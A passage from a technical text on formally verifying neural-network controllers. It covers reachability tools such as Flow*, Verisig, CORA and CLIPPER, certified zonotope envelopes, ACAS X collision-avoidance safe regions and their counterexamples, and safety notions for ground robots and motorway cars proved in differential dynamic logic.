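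1. Find a polynomial. Putting the constant v₀ into the right-hand side and integrating gives v₀ − v₀²t/100. Repeating this procedure, called Picard iteration, would give more accurate polynomials.
2. Find an error interval. Guess that the error stays within ±0.04 m/s, put the polynomial plus this interval into the right-hand side, and integrate again. The new error lies between −0.005 and 0.038. Because this range is inside the guess, the guess is correct.

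A fixed-point theorem justifies the second step, which may look circular. If the new error had not been inside the guess, the tool would have tried a larger interval. At v₀ = 10, the polynomial gives 9.5 m/s after half a second, while the true speed is about 9.524 m/s. The error is about 0.024 m/s, well within the interval.

The Taylor model at the end of one step is the initial set for the next. The Flow* tool paper by Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan describes how the tool adapts the step length and the polynomial degree during the computation. Guards are again difficult, because the part of a Taylor model that satisfies a guard is usually not a Taylor model. Flow* has to enclose that part in a new Taylor model, which adds to the error.

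### Passing sets through a network

Verisig brings networks into this framework by turning them into hybrid automata. It handles networks with sigmoid units, which compute σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). For a fixed input x, let g(t) = σ(tx). Then

```
g'  =  x·g·(1 - g),     g(0) = 1/2,     g(1) = σ(x)
```

Solving this differential equation over one unit of time therefore computes the sigmoid. For x = 2, g starts at 0.5, initially grows at a rate of 0.5 and ends at about 0.881. Each layer of the network becomes a location in which these equations run in artificial time while the train's state stays fixed. The result is an ordinary hybrid automaton, which Flow* can analyse. Verisig 2.0 adds preconditioning to keep the error intervals of the Taylor models small.

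The method adds a differential equation for every unit, so later tools pass sets through the layers directly. Many use zonotopes, which consist of a centre plus fixed vectors, each multiplied by a parameter between −1 and 1. If the train starts braking at d = 20 + λ₁ and v = 10 + λ₂, half a second later its possible states are

```
d  =  15.5 + λ₁ - 0.5·λ₂        v  =  8 + λ₂
```

The shared parameter λ₂ encodes the fact that faster trains are closer to the stopping point. Multiplying a zonotope by a weight matrix and adding a constant vector gives exactly another zonotope, but applying a ReLU unit does not. If the unit's input z lies between −2 and 6, a tool can write its output as 0.75z + e, where e is a new parameter between 0 and 1.5.

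Other tools use variants of this representation. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, in which the parameters can be multiplied together. NNV uses star sets, in which the parameters obey linear constraints. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), NNV can compute either exact or enclosing sets layer by layer.

A reachability tool should keep track of how the network's output depends on the state. Suppose a train's speed v is between 8 and 10 m/s, and its controller sets the braking rate to 0.4v and holds it for half a second. The speed is then 0.8v, which lies between 6.4 and 8 m/s. A tool that stores the braking rate only as an interval, from 3.2 to 4 m/s², must also allow for a train at 8 m/s braking at 4 m/s² and one at 10 m/s braking at 3.2 m/s², so it computes a range of 6 to 8.4 m/s. In each cycle the true range narrows by a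 fifth while the computed range widens by a fifth. After ten cycles, the true range is about 0.2 m/s wide and the computed range is more than 12 m/s wide.

### Tools from 2026

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) addresses this loss of information. Earlier tools that combined Taylor models with fast network bounds typically converted the Taylor models to intervals first. The paper's tool, DiffReach, instead bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions with the same slope, so the result is again a Taylor model.

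DiffReach, which runs on a graphics processor, took about 0.2 seconds to enclose two seconds of flight by six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total. In the position variables, the enclosures were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs. Longer periods were much harder: in tests on a single quadrotor over periods up to five times longer than in the main experiments, 42% of the continuous-time enclosures became infinitely large. Splitting the initial sets reduced this to 24%.

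Shen and Chou also add the size of the reachable sets to the training loss. The resulting networks performed only slightly worse and had much smaller enclosures. As with training against a network verifier, it can be easier to train a network that is easy to verify than to build a tool that can verify any network.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies branch-and-bound, the method of bounding and splitting that alpha-beta-CROWN uses, to the whole loop. Its tool, CLIPPER, computes linear bounds for the network and the plant together over all time steps. It can split the range of a state variable at any time step or the input range of a single network unit. For the ReLU unit above, splitting at z = 0 removes the error e because the unit is linear on each side.

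CLIPPER solved ten of 12 problems from ARCH-COMP 2025, an annual competition for tools of this kind. The next best tools, CORA and immrax, solved eight and seven. For four of CLIPPER's ten, "solved" means that it computed the reachable sets of a system that does not meet its requirement. CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds on a cruise-control problem that took CORA 60 seconds. But CORA was faster on three problems with turning vehicles, probably because CLIPPER encloses states in boxes, which are prone to the wrapping effect. No tool solved the 12-variable quadrotor problem or the spacecraft docking problem.

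These results apply to simplified versions of the problems. Akinwande and colleagues replaced each differential equation with Euler steps, which hold every rate of change constant during each step. With half-second steps, this would make the train look safer than it is. Suppose the train is 20.2 m from the stopping point and accelerates from 10 m/s. An Euler step puts it 15.2 m away at 11 m/s, which is just far enough to stop. The true distance is 14.95 m, which is too short. Shorter steps reduce this error, but a proof for the real motion would still have to bound it.

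Xie and Alanwar examine a limit of Taylor models. The Taylor series of the sigmoid around 0 converges only for inputs between −π and π, so no polynomial degree is high enough for a set from −4 to 4. For a sigmoid ten times as steep, the limit is about ±0.31. The series converges over the narrowest range when it is centred on 0, where a network choosing between two actions would switch from one to the other. A tool can split the set into narrower pieces, but it must then analyse each one.

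Enclosures can use Chebyshev polynomials, which are fitted to the whole range at once, instead of Taylor polynomials. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, a Taylor enclosure of degree 10 was 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure was only 1.3 times as wide. Switching to Chebyshev polynomials also turned some closed-loop results from "unknown" to "proven", but it makes no difference for systems whose equations contain only polynomials.

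### When to use which

The table compares reachability tools with proofs in dL, including proofs that a network stays inside an envelope.

| | Reachability tools | Proofs in dL |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | usually seconds; unlimited only at a fixed point | unlimited |
| Starting set | usually a small region | every state in the invariant |
| Parameters such as A, B and T | numbers or narrow ranges | can remain symbols |
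| Dimension | over 100 variables for affine systems, 72 in a recent nonlinear example | usually few, because quantifier elimination is slow |
| Human effort | choosing step lengths, degrees and other settings | finding invariants and often guiding the proof |
| Code to trust | the whole tool, usually with floating-point arithmetic | a small kernel, an arithmetic solver and any network verifier |

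A reachability tool is the better choice for a manoeuvre with a known start and a definite end, such as a landing or a lane change. It also suits systems with many variables and no known safe envelope. For some systems, such as a 72-variable swarm, it is the only practical option because nobody could realistically find an invariant by hand.

A dL proof is the better choice for a controller that runs indefinitely, or for a family of machines with different parameters. It works best when engineers can find the invariant by physical reasoning, as with the train's braking distance. It also saves work if they retrain the network often, because they only have to check the new network against the envelope, whereas a reachability tool must analyse the whole loop again.

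### The cruise-control comparison

Teuber and colleagues compared their network verifier N³V with four reachability tools on their adaptive cruise control:

| Tool | Settings tried | Time | Share of states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 4 | 711 s | 0.009% | safe for 0.1 s |
| JuliaReach | 4 | – | 0.009% | unknown |
| CORA | 10 | – | 0.009% | unknown |
| POLAR | 12 | – | 0.009% | unknown |
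| N³V | 1 | 124 s | 100% | safe for unlimited time |

NNV covered 0.1 seconds, which is one control cycle. If the other states took equally long, NNV would take about three months to cover one cycle for all of them.

This comparison makes the difference between the methods look larger than it is. The researchers ran it themselves, on their own benchmark, with tools from the 2022 competition. N³V also had a large advantage because it relied on an envelope already proved safe, and the 124 seconds do not include the work on that proof. The 100% applies only to the chosen range of states, and the retrained network still needs a braking fallback at very short distances. CLIPPER took half a second on another cruise-control problem, which suggests that newer tools would do better, although that problem covers only 50 time steps.

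In a second experiment, Teuber and colleagues tried to use NNV to show that no control cycle leads out of the envelope's invariant, which would have proved safety for unlimited time. But the edge of the invariant is curved, and NNV accepts only linear conditions. The same problem arises for the train, whose invariant at 10 m/s starts at 12.5 m. A box that starts at 12 m includes trains that cannot stop in time, so the proof must fail, while a box that starts at 13 m leaves out the trains with the least room for error.

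The researchers chose the second option and left out states near the edge. With one combination of settings, NNV then "verified" the retrained network for distances between 2 and 3, but it also "verified" the original network, which was known to be unsafe. The approximation of the invariant caused this error, since NNV analyzed only the states it was given. Finer approximations might help, but covering the edge completely requires either curved conditions or an invariant with straight edges.

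### Certifying a computed envelope

Hellwig and colleagues combine the two traditions by using invariants with straight edges. Reachability software proposes an envelope in the form of a zonotope, and dL theorems certify it. The software looks for a robust control invariant set, a set of states S with permitted actions that meet three conditions:

- After one sampling period with any permitted action, the system is in S again.
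- During the period, the system stays in the safe region, although it may briefly leave S.
- The actuators can carry out every permitted action.

These conditions and the induction rule that Hellwig and colleagues proved in dL together extend an analysis of one sampling period to unlimited time. The enclosures do not keep growing from cycle to cycle, because every cycle starts again from S.

The software uses floating-point arithmetic, and nobody has verified its code, so its result is only a proposal. Certification takes four steps:

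1. Round the numbers that describe the zonotope to exact fractions.
2. Compute a Taylor model of the motion during one period. KeYmaera X proves its error interval by showing that the bounds move apart faster than the error can grow.
3. Enclose the Taylor model in new zonotopes, one for the end of the period and one for the whole period.
4. Prove that the first lies inside the original zonotope and the second inside the safe region.

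The last step would be too slow with quantifier elimination, because the zonotopes typically have ten to twenty parameters. Instead, a numerical solver finds a witness, a formula that calculates the outer zonotope's parameters from those of the inner one. Take the braking train's zonotope above and the box d = 15.5 + 1.5μ₁, v = 8 + μ₂. A witness is

```
μ₁  =  (2/3)·λ₁ - (1/3)·λ₂        μ₂  =  λ₂
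```

Substituting these values into the box gives exactly the train's states. Since λ₁ and λ₂ lie between −1 and 1, μ₁ and μ₂ do too, so every state of the train is in the box. This check needs only multiplication and addition. If the outer set is slightly larger than necessary, the theorem still applies when the witness has small rounding errors, so a fast floating-point solver can find the witness. A failed search does not rule out containment, because one zonotope can lie inside another without a witness of this kind.

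Hellwig and colleagues try the method on two small systems. The first is a 1 kg mass pushed back and forth by a force of up to 1 newton. The mass must stay within 1 m of the centre and below 1 m/s. The second is a model of a jet engine with two variables, mass flow and pressure rise. For each system, they computed an invariant set and a Taylor model, then checked containment by looking at plots of the sets. They state that their containment theorem would supply the formal proof, but they did not carry out that proof.

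The examples also include disturbances that the dL model leaves out. For the mass, the proved error bound on the speed is 10⁻⁷ m/s after one period of 0.1 s, but the permitted disturbance of 0.1 m/s² can change the speed by 0.01 m/s in that time. The numerical software accounted for the disturbances, but a finished certificate of this form would cover only undisturbed motion. For the jet engine, the sign of the squared term in the printed polynomial does not match the printed equation, so anyone reusing the polynomial would need to recompute it.

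The examples therefore show how the method would work, but they are not yet complete certificates. Each has only two state variables, so they also provide little evidence about larger systems, where the method would be most useful. If the method does scale, it could also make networks easier to check. A zonotope has flat faces, so the requirement that a network stay inside such an envelope is linear, and standard network verifiers could in principle check it without N³V's treatment of curved conditions.

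## Case study: airborne collision avoidance

ACAS X is an aircraft collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing as the successor to TCAS. Researchers have applied most of the procedure described so far to ACAS X. They modelled it in dL, proved an envelope safe, compared the envelope with the system's decisions, and later checked neural networks that do the same job.

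ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilot to change or keep the vertical speed, but never to turn. Its purpose is to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft are simultaneously within 500 ft (152 m) of each other horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically. It has 16 advisories for encounters with one other aircraft, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more". A further message, "clear of conflict", means the pilot need not act.

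ACAS X takes its advice from a large table of scores. To compute the table, its developers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to several possible next states with known probabilities. A near collision has a large negative value, and an advisory has a small one because needless alerts disturb pilots. An optimisation then computes the expected total for each action in each state. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the table's entries, adds some corrections and picks the action with the best score. If a near collision scored −1,000 and an advisory −1, the system would issue no advisory that reduced the risk of a near collision by less than one in a thousand. Because the scores balance safety against needless alerts, the table's advice is not guaranteed to satisfy a safety proof in every state.

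### The model and its safe regions

The table is too large to include in a hybrid program. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) instead determines, for each advisory, the states in which following it is safe, then compares the table with these regions. The ownship is the aircraft that carries ACAS X, and the intruder is the other aircraft. In the model, both fly straight at constant horizontal speed, and the intruder's vertical speed is also constant.

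Let r be the horizontal distance, c the speed at which it shrinks, h the intruder's height above the ownship, and v the ownship's vertical speed relative to the intruder. An advisory consists of a target vertical speed u and a direction w, which is 1 for "at least u" and −1 for "at most u". With numbers in place of some symbols, the simplest model, a head-on encounter, is:

```
advise  =  ?true  ∪  ( (w := -1 ∪ w := 1); u := *; ?L )
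pilot   =  a := *
motion  =  { r' = -c, h' = -v, v' = a  &  w·v >= w·u  or  w·a >= 8 }

L   →   [(advise; pilot; motion)*]  ( |r| > 500  or  |h| > 100 )
```

The test `?L` is the guard for a new advisory, and `?true` keeps the old one, so the controller always has an option. The pilot can choose any acceleration and change it at any time, except that until the aircraft reaches the target speed, the evolution domain requires an acceleration towards it of at least 8 ft/s², about a quarter of gravitational acceleration. The theorem assumes that pilots respond this way, so it does not cover a pilot who ignores the advice. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen after TCAS and air traffic control had given conflicting advice.

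The safe region L follows from the least that an obedient pilot can do. For a climb advisory, let n(t) be the height the ownship has gained after t seconds if the pilot accelerates at exactly 8 ft/s² and then holds the target speed. Any other obedient pilot is at least as high, so the advisory is safe if

```
L:   for all t >= 0:    |r - c·t| > 500   or   h < n(t) - 100
```

At every moment, the intruder must be far enough away horizontally or more than 100 ft below this minimal path. If the ownship is descending when the pilot receives the advisory, the upper edge of the safe region falls along a parabola, then stays level for 1,000 ft, the width of the forbidden zone. It then rises along a second parabola and ends in a straight line at the advised climb rate. Positions above the path are not safe because the pilot may climb faster than advised.

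Suppose both aircraft fly level at the same height and approach each other at 800 ft/s (about 470 knots). The advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft/min, which is 25 ft/s. The ownship reaches this climb rate after 3.125 seconds. It has gained 39 ft by then and 100 ft after 5.56 seconds. The intruder must still be more than 500 ft away at that point, so the advisory is safe if the aircraft start more than 4,950 ft apart.

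Pilots need time to react, and ACAS X's specification allows them up to 5 seconds, or 3 seconds if the advisory strengthens an earlier one. A second model therefore lets the pilot accelerate in any direction, within a limit, until the delay ends. The table shows the effect of a 3-second delay on the example.

| Pilot | 100 ft gained after | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| reacts immediately | 5.6 s | 4,950 ft |
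| stays level for 3 s, then climbs | 8.6 s | 7,350 ft |
| accelerates downwards at a third of gravity for 3 s, then climbs | 17.0 s | 14,130 ft |

The safe region has to cover the case in the last row. The extra distance comes mostly from the assumption about what the pilot does during the delay, and less from the delay itself.

The delayed model also covers "clear of conflict", where ACAS X issues no advisory. This is safe if some advisory would still be safe one second later, when ACAS X can next issue one.

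Aircraft rarely meet exactly head-on, but a theorem proved in KeYmaera reduces other straight-line encounters to the head-on case. If the horizontal paths would pass 300 ft apart, the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with a radius of √(500² − 300²) = 400 ft instead of 500. If they would pass more than 500 ft apart, no near collision is possible.

The formula L contains "for all t", which makes it convenient for the proof but slow to evaluate billions of times. Quantifier elimination could in theory remove the quantifier, but with up to 18 variables, Jeannin and colleagues judged that it would take unreasonably long. Instead, they wrote an explicit formula for the region's edge by hand, piece by piece, and proved in KeYmaera X that it is equivalent to L. They had first tried to prove the model safe directly with the explicit formula, which was much harder. *Refactoring-as-Propositions*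 uses this pair of formulas as a test case and transfers the safety theorem from one to the other as a proved refactoring.

### Advice that a later advisory can rescue

L requires an advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever. When ACAS X's designers saw the first results, they objected that this was too strict. Early in an encounter, the system often gives mild advice such as "do not climb" and strengthens it only if the aircraft keep converging. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also define an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make the encounter safe.

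If the aircraft in the example with an immediate reaction start 4,700 ft apart, they come within 500 ft horizontally after 5.25 seconds. With a target climb rate of 1,500 ft/min, the ownship has gained only 92 ft by then, so the advisory is not safe. But if ACAS X raises the target to 2,500 ft/min after one second, the ownship keeps accelerating and gains 110 ft in the same time, which makes the first advisory safeable.

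Computing such regions also requires upper limits on how fast the pilot climbs and accelerates. These limits determine the aircraft's highest and lowest possible positions at the time of the second advisory. The first advisory passes the test if the strongest climb from the lowest position clears the intruder, or if the strongest descent from the highest position does. The test is conservative because it fixes the direction of the second advisory in advance, whereas the real system can choose it based on what the pilot has done.

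KeYmaera X proved that a system that gives only safeable advice has no near collisions. However, this model has no `?true` option, and Jeannin and colleagues had not formally proved that another safeable advisory always exists when the first one expires. If none existed, the safety claim would be vacuous for the rest of the flight. A proof of `⟨advise⟩ true` for every state the model can reach when the first advisory expires would rule this out.

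### Comparing the regions with the real table

Because the regions are plain formulas, a table entry can be checked with arithmetic alone, without simulating the flight. A state is a counterexample if the table's advisory fails this check but another advisory would pass. States where no advisory passes, for example because the aircraft are already too close, are not counterexamples.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues first tested version 12 of the table on 4,461,600 head-on states. The advice failed in 44,306 of them, or 1.0% (the paper prints 1.2%), and in 11,524 of these every other advisory would have failed too. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), they then checked version 13 at every grid point. The 2016 article added the test for safeable advice, with 16 combinations of delay and acceleration limits. This test took about eight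 days on 480 processor cores.

| Version and test | States | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| 12, safe forever, no delay | 4.46 million | 32,782 (0.7%) |
| 13, safe forever, no delay | 648.6 billion | 15.6 billion (2.4%) |
| 13, safe forever, 3 s delay | 648.6 billion | 15.2 billion (2.3%) |
| 13, safeable, 16 settings | 648.6 billion | 32 to 899 million (at most 0.14%) |

The percentages for version 13 may be too low. The 2016 article reports almost the same number of failures for the "safe forever" test, but states that this test covered only the roughly 196 billion states in which no advisory was yet in force. The failures make up about 8% of those states. None of these figures is a probability of collision, because the grid points are not distributed like real encounters. A lower count is also not always an improvement, because a longer delay can turn a counterexample into a state that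 no advisory can resolve, which removes it from the count.

In one counterexample, following the table's advice makes the encounter more dangerous. The aircraft are 4,000 ft apart and closing at only 180 ft/s. The intruder is 1,200 ft higher and descending at 3,000 ft/min, while the ownship is climbing at the same rate. Without any advice, the ownship would be more than 700 ft above the intruder when they came within 500 ft horizontally. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys, the ownship levels off after gaining about 156 ft, and the intruder descends to within 100 ft of its altitude about 19 seconds after the start. A later advisory could still prevent this.

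The developers traced this error largely to the table's inaccurate estimate of the time until the aircraft meet, and began improving that part of the system. They had already found a similar "do not climb" case through simulation. The researchers also turned counterexamples into test encounters for the full system. ACAS X resolved many of the "safe forever" failures with later advisories, which supports the designers' objection.

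The safeable counterexamples are more worrying. In one, both aircraft are descending, 1,500 ft apart with a height difference of 300 ft. The table's advice is to maintain the descent. With the assumed delays, an immediate climb would prevent a near collision, but no later advisory that the analysis allows can do so.

Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the developers of ACAS X three ways to build the regions into the system. The developers could penalise unsafe advice when optimising the table, add a penalty to the scores in flight, or put a ModelPlex-style monitor after the table. Only the monitor would come with a proof, which would hold under the model's assumptions.

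The comparison is a very thorough test but does not verify ACAS X. Between grid points, interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best at any neighbouring point. The comparison also omits the corrections ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground, and assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds.

### The neural networks

Other researchers have trained neural networks to give the vertical advice. Teuber and colleagues used VerSAILLE and Mosaic to check a published set of these networks against Jeannin's envelope. The set has one network for each previous advisory. Each network has six layers of 45 units and chooses among nine outputs. The check covered intruders in level flight, height differences up to 8,000 ft, vertical speeds up to 100 ft/s, and times from 6 to 40 seconds before the potential near collision.

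| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Counterexample regions | First one found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – | – |
| do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – | – |
| descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
| strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
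| strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
| strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

The kind of mistake the network makes is more informative about danger than the number of regions, which depends on how finely the network's units divide the input space. The invariant guarantees that the advisory already in force is safe if the pilot keeps following it, so in every counterexample the network replaces safe advice with advice that fails the test.

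In the example that Teuber and colleagues plot, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network then advises a descent at 1,500 ft/min or more, and a near collision follows six seconds later. To illustrate how this can happen, suppose the ownship is climbing at 25 ft/s and is 20 ft above an intruder in level flight, six seconds before the two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally. If the ownship keeps climbing at that rate, it will be 170 ft above the intruder at that point. If the pilot reverses the climb with an acceleration of one third of gravity, the ownship returns to its starting height after 4.7 seconds and ends up about 13 ft below the intruder.

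Teuber and colleagues used the "safe forever" region with an immediate reaction, the same test that ACAS X's designers had found too strict. Some of the counterexamples may therefore be harmless because a later advisory would correct them. With six seconds left, a later advisory has little time to do so, particularly if the pilot needs three seconds to react.

The two positive results are also limited. They assume that the pilot reacts at once, and they do not cover new advice in the last six seconds, so during that time the guarantee holds only if the last advisory stays in force. Teuber and colleagues also ignored "clear of conflict", so a network that wrongly gives no alert would still pass. This omission is serious because the 2015 comparison found cases where the table dangerously gave no alert. A partial check of intruders that climb or descend found counterexamples even for the two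 networks that had passed, so none of the eight networks is proved safe for intruders in general.

### Using the envelope again

Researchers used the same kind of safe region to check two versions of the table and then eight networks, without a new proof about the motion of aircraft. This was possible because the proof doesn't refer to the table and treats delays and accelerations as symbols. However, the results for the networks also rest on the proof's assumptions that aircraft fly straight and that the pilot follows the advisories, and a better network verifier cannot remove either assumption.

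Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) later relaxed one of these assumptions in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. They let the intruder manoeuvre as an opponent in a hybrid game and proved new safe regions in KeYmaera X. Their theorems require the intruder's vertical acceleration to be limited enough for the ownship to overcome the intruder's worst manoeuvre. Without such a limit, an intruder that can climb and descend faster than an airliner could cancel out any advice ACAS X gives.

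## Case study: ground robots and cars among moving traffic

The ACAS X model counts every near collision as a failure, whoever caused it. That definition doesn't work for a robot among people, because someone can walk into a robot that is standing still in a corner. No controller can prevent that, so engineers have to decide which collisions the robot is responsible for before they can prove it safe. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves controllers safe under four different definitions of this responsibility.

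### Four meanings of "safe"

Each answer gives the robot a responsibility and makes an assumption about the obstacles:

| Notion | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| static safety | it never touches an obstacle | they never move |
| passive safety | it never touches an obstacle while it is moving | their speed is at most V |
| passive friendly safety | passive safety, and it leaves obstacles enough room to stop | they also react within τ seconds and can brake at b₀ or more |
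| passive orientation safety | passive safety towards obstacles in its field of view | their speed is at most V, and those out of view keep clear of the robot |

The robot drives forwards along circular arcs, accelerates at up to A, brakes at b and makes a decision at least every T seconds. For the first three notions, it may accelerate only if its distance from every obstacle is greater than:

```
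static              S  =  vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)
passive             P  =  S + V·( T + (v + AT)/b )
passive friendly    F  =  P + τV + V²/(2b₀)
```

S is the distance in the train's guard G. P adds the distance an obstacle can cover before the robot stops, and F adds the distance the obstacle needs to react and stop.

Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, with A = b = 1 m/s² and T = 0.1 s. Then S is 0.71 m. If pedestrians walk at up to 1.5 m/s, one can cover 1.8 m in the 1.2 s before the robot stops, so P is 2.51 m. If pedestrians react within 0.5 s and slow down at 1.5 m/s² or more, they need at most another 1.5 m to stop, so F is 4.01 m.

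A passively safe robot may stop 1 m in front of a pedestrian who needs 1.5 m to stop. If the pedestrian hits the robot, the theorem still holds because the robot was stationary. Passive friendly safety rules out this behaviour, but it can't prevent a collision with a pedestrian who doesn't notice the robot and keeps walking.

The formula for passive friendly safety contains both modalities. After every run of the robot, the obstacle must have some run in which it stops without a collision. In the model for passive safety, the obstacle can change its speed instantly, which would make this claim trivial, so Mitsch and colleagues give it an acceleration in a second model. As printed, this second model doesn't limit how hard the obstacle can brake, so the useful part of the guarantee is the distance τV + V²/(2b₀), which the theorem also includes.

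Passive orientation safety suits a robot that can't see behind itself. Under plain passive safety, an obstacle close behind could force such a robot to stop when driving away would be better. Passive orientation safety avoids this, but it requires the robot to be able to stop inside the area it saw when it chose its path, because an obstacle might be just outside. With a 90° field of view, an arc leaves this area after the robot has turned by 90°. The robot needs 0.71 m to stop, so the arc up to that point must be longer than 0.71 m, which means its radius must be more than 0.45 m.

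### Errors and needless caution

A position error of up to 10 cm raises the distance required by the passive condition from 2.51 to 2.61 m. Mitsch and colleagues model imperfect actuators by multiplying the commanded acceleration by an unknown factor between a known minimum and 1. In the worst case, the robot accelerates fully and then brakes as weakly as the minimum allows. If the brakes deliver only 80% of the command, the required distance rises from 2.51 to 3.07 m. Most of this increase, 0.41 m, is the extra distance the pedestrian covers because the robot takes longer to stop.

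The conditions are also stricter than necessary because they assume full acceleration. Between 2.25 and 2.51 m, the robot must brake even though it could safely keep its speed. A refined controller instead checks the acceleration it will apply.

Another refinement concerns tight curves. A robot driving at 4 m/s around a circle of radius 0.32 m never gets more than 0.64 m from where it started, but with a reaction time of one second, the original condition requires at least 4 m of clearance. The refined condition measures the obstacle's distance from the circle instead. This is more restrictive for a slow robot on a large circle, where an obstacle may be close to a part of the circle that the robot won't reach before it stops. The controller therefore accepts a path if either condition holds.

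### Following a planned path

Bohrer and colleagues avoid the question of blame by leaving obstacles to a separate route planner. The planner supplies waypoints, each with a position, the curvature of the path to it and a permitted range of speeds. Here the robot counts as safe if it stays within a tolerance ε of the path and keeps its speed in the permitted range whenever it is within ε of the waypoint.

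On a straight path, a robot that will exceed the upper speed limit u may choose the acceleration a for the next cycle if its distance from the waypoint is at least

```
vT + aT²/2 + ((v + aT)² - u²)/(2B) + ε
```

With the train's numbers, together with a limit of 5 m/s and a tolerance of 1 m, this distance is 18.25 m at 10 m/s. Setting u and ε to 0 gives the distance in G again. On curves, everything except the final ε is multiplied by a factor of at most 4, because the inner edge of a curved path is shorter than the outer edge.

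They also proved a liveness theorem. However long the robot has been driving, if it is still moving and has not passed the waypoint, some sequence of permitted accelerations brings it to the waypoint at a permitted speed. The safety proof took 279 user interactions and the liveness proof took 589.

They then tested a monitor derived from the model in AirSim, a driving simulator, with a tolerance of 1 m. The "bang-bang" controller switches between full left and full right steering, while the PD controllers steer more sharply the further the car is from its intended position and heading. The table shows how often the controller monitor and the plant monitor failed, in that order:

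| Course | Bang-bang | Slow PD | Fast PD | Human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium turns | 0.5%, 36.8% | 0.1%, 8.2% | 0.2%, 14% | 1.1%, 41.3% |
| tight turns | 1.0%, 18.6% | 1.0%, 4.0% | 4.7%, 11% | 3.6%, 21.1% |
| wide curves at about 29 m/s | not completed | 0.2%, 66% | 0.2%, 66% | 0.3%, 48% |

The monitor rarely overrode the controllers, none of which was a neural network, and Bohrer and colleagues report no safety violations. But on the fast course, the PD-controlled car's motion failed the plant monitor 66% of the time, so the safety theorem did not cover most of that drive. The lack of violations there is therefore evidence about the simulated car and its controllers rather than the proof.

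### A reward taken from a proof

In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues trained networks using a formal definition of waypoint feasibility. Each waypoint specifies a position and a heading, and it is feasible if the vehicle can be steered to it within a set error. With ordinary coordinates, the formulas were so large that attempts to simplify them took hours. They therefore described the vehicle by two turning points, the centres of its tightest possible left and right turns. The vehicle has reached the waypoint when both points are close to where they would be if it were at the waypoint with the right heading.

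A proof in KeYmaera X shows that safe actions keep the vehicle in the region from which the waypoint is feasible, and that a safe action exists everywhere in this region until the vehicle arrives. The proof took several person-months.

These theorems guarantee that an action is safe for some positive time but give no minimum, so a computer with a fixed cycle might be too slow. They also don't show that the vehicle ever arrives, since a vehicle that stands still also stays in the region.

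The same turning points supply the reward for training. If l and r are their positions and l* and r* their targets, the reward at each step is

```
-√( |l - l*|² + |r - r*|² )  -  λ·max(0, v - limit)
```

where λ sets the penalty for speeding. This combines errors in position and heading without a separate weight for each. If the tightest turn has a radius of 5 m, a heading error of 10° costs as much as a position error of 0.87 m.

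In a simple simulation, an early network reached over 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints. It did less well on a real off-road vehicle, the MRZR, whose controls were less responsive and accurate than the simulated ones. The planner also generated waypoints outside the feasible region, partly because the first definition of feasibility was too strict. Kopylov and colleagues relaxed the definition, redid the proof and retrained the network in a more accurate simulator.

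Test users reported that the new network followed paths more closely than the old controller, though the network sometimes accelerated too aggressively. The verified monitor worked only in the simple simulation because it is based on a model with instantaneous steering, which the real vehicle doesn't have. Although the network drove better on the real vehicle, the proof did not apply there.

### Two cars on a motorway

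*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, by Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, addresses a case study set for the 2025 ABZ conference on formal methods. A neural network drives a car on a motorway in highway-env, an open-source simulator. The dL model covers one lane and one other car, which can change its acceleration at any moment. The controlled car's reaction time can vary up to T seconds, and its braking force can vary within known bounds.

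Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, with the controlled car behind. The front car can brake at up to 8 m/s² and stop in 56.25 m, while the controlled car can rely on only 5 m/s² and may need 90 m. The controlled car needs a gap of more than 33.75 m even if it brakes immediately. It needs more than 63.75 m to keep its speed for another second before braking, and more than 77.15 m to accelerate at 2 m/s² for that second.

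If the controlled car is in front, it has to avoid being hit from behind. This requirement is stronger than passive safety, which a robot can satisfy by stopping. The controlled car's fallback is to accelerate, and in the worst case the car behind accelerates to the speed limit. For an observer moving at the speed limit, this is the same problem as before with braking and acceleration exchanged.

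KeYmaera X proved that both cases stay collision-free for unlimited time, provided the initial gap is large enough for the fallback. The proofs do not cover a car with traffic both ahead and behind, where one fallback may require braking and the other acceleration.

### Monitoring, shielding and verification

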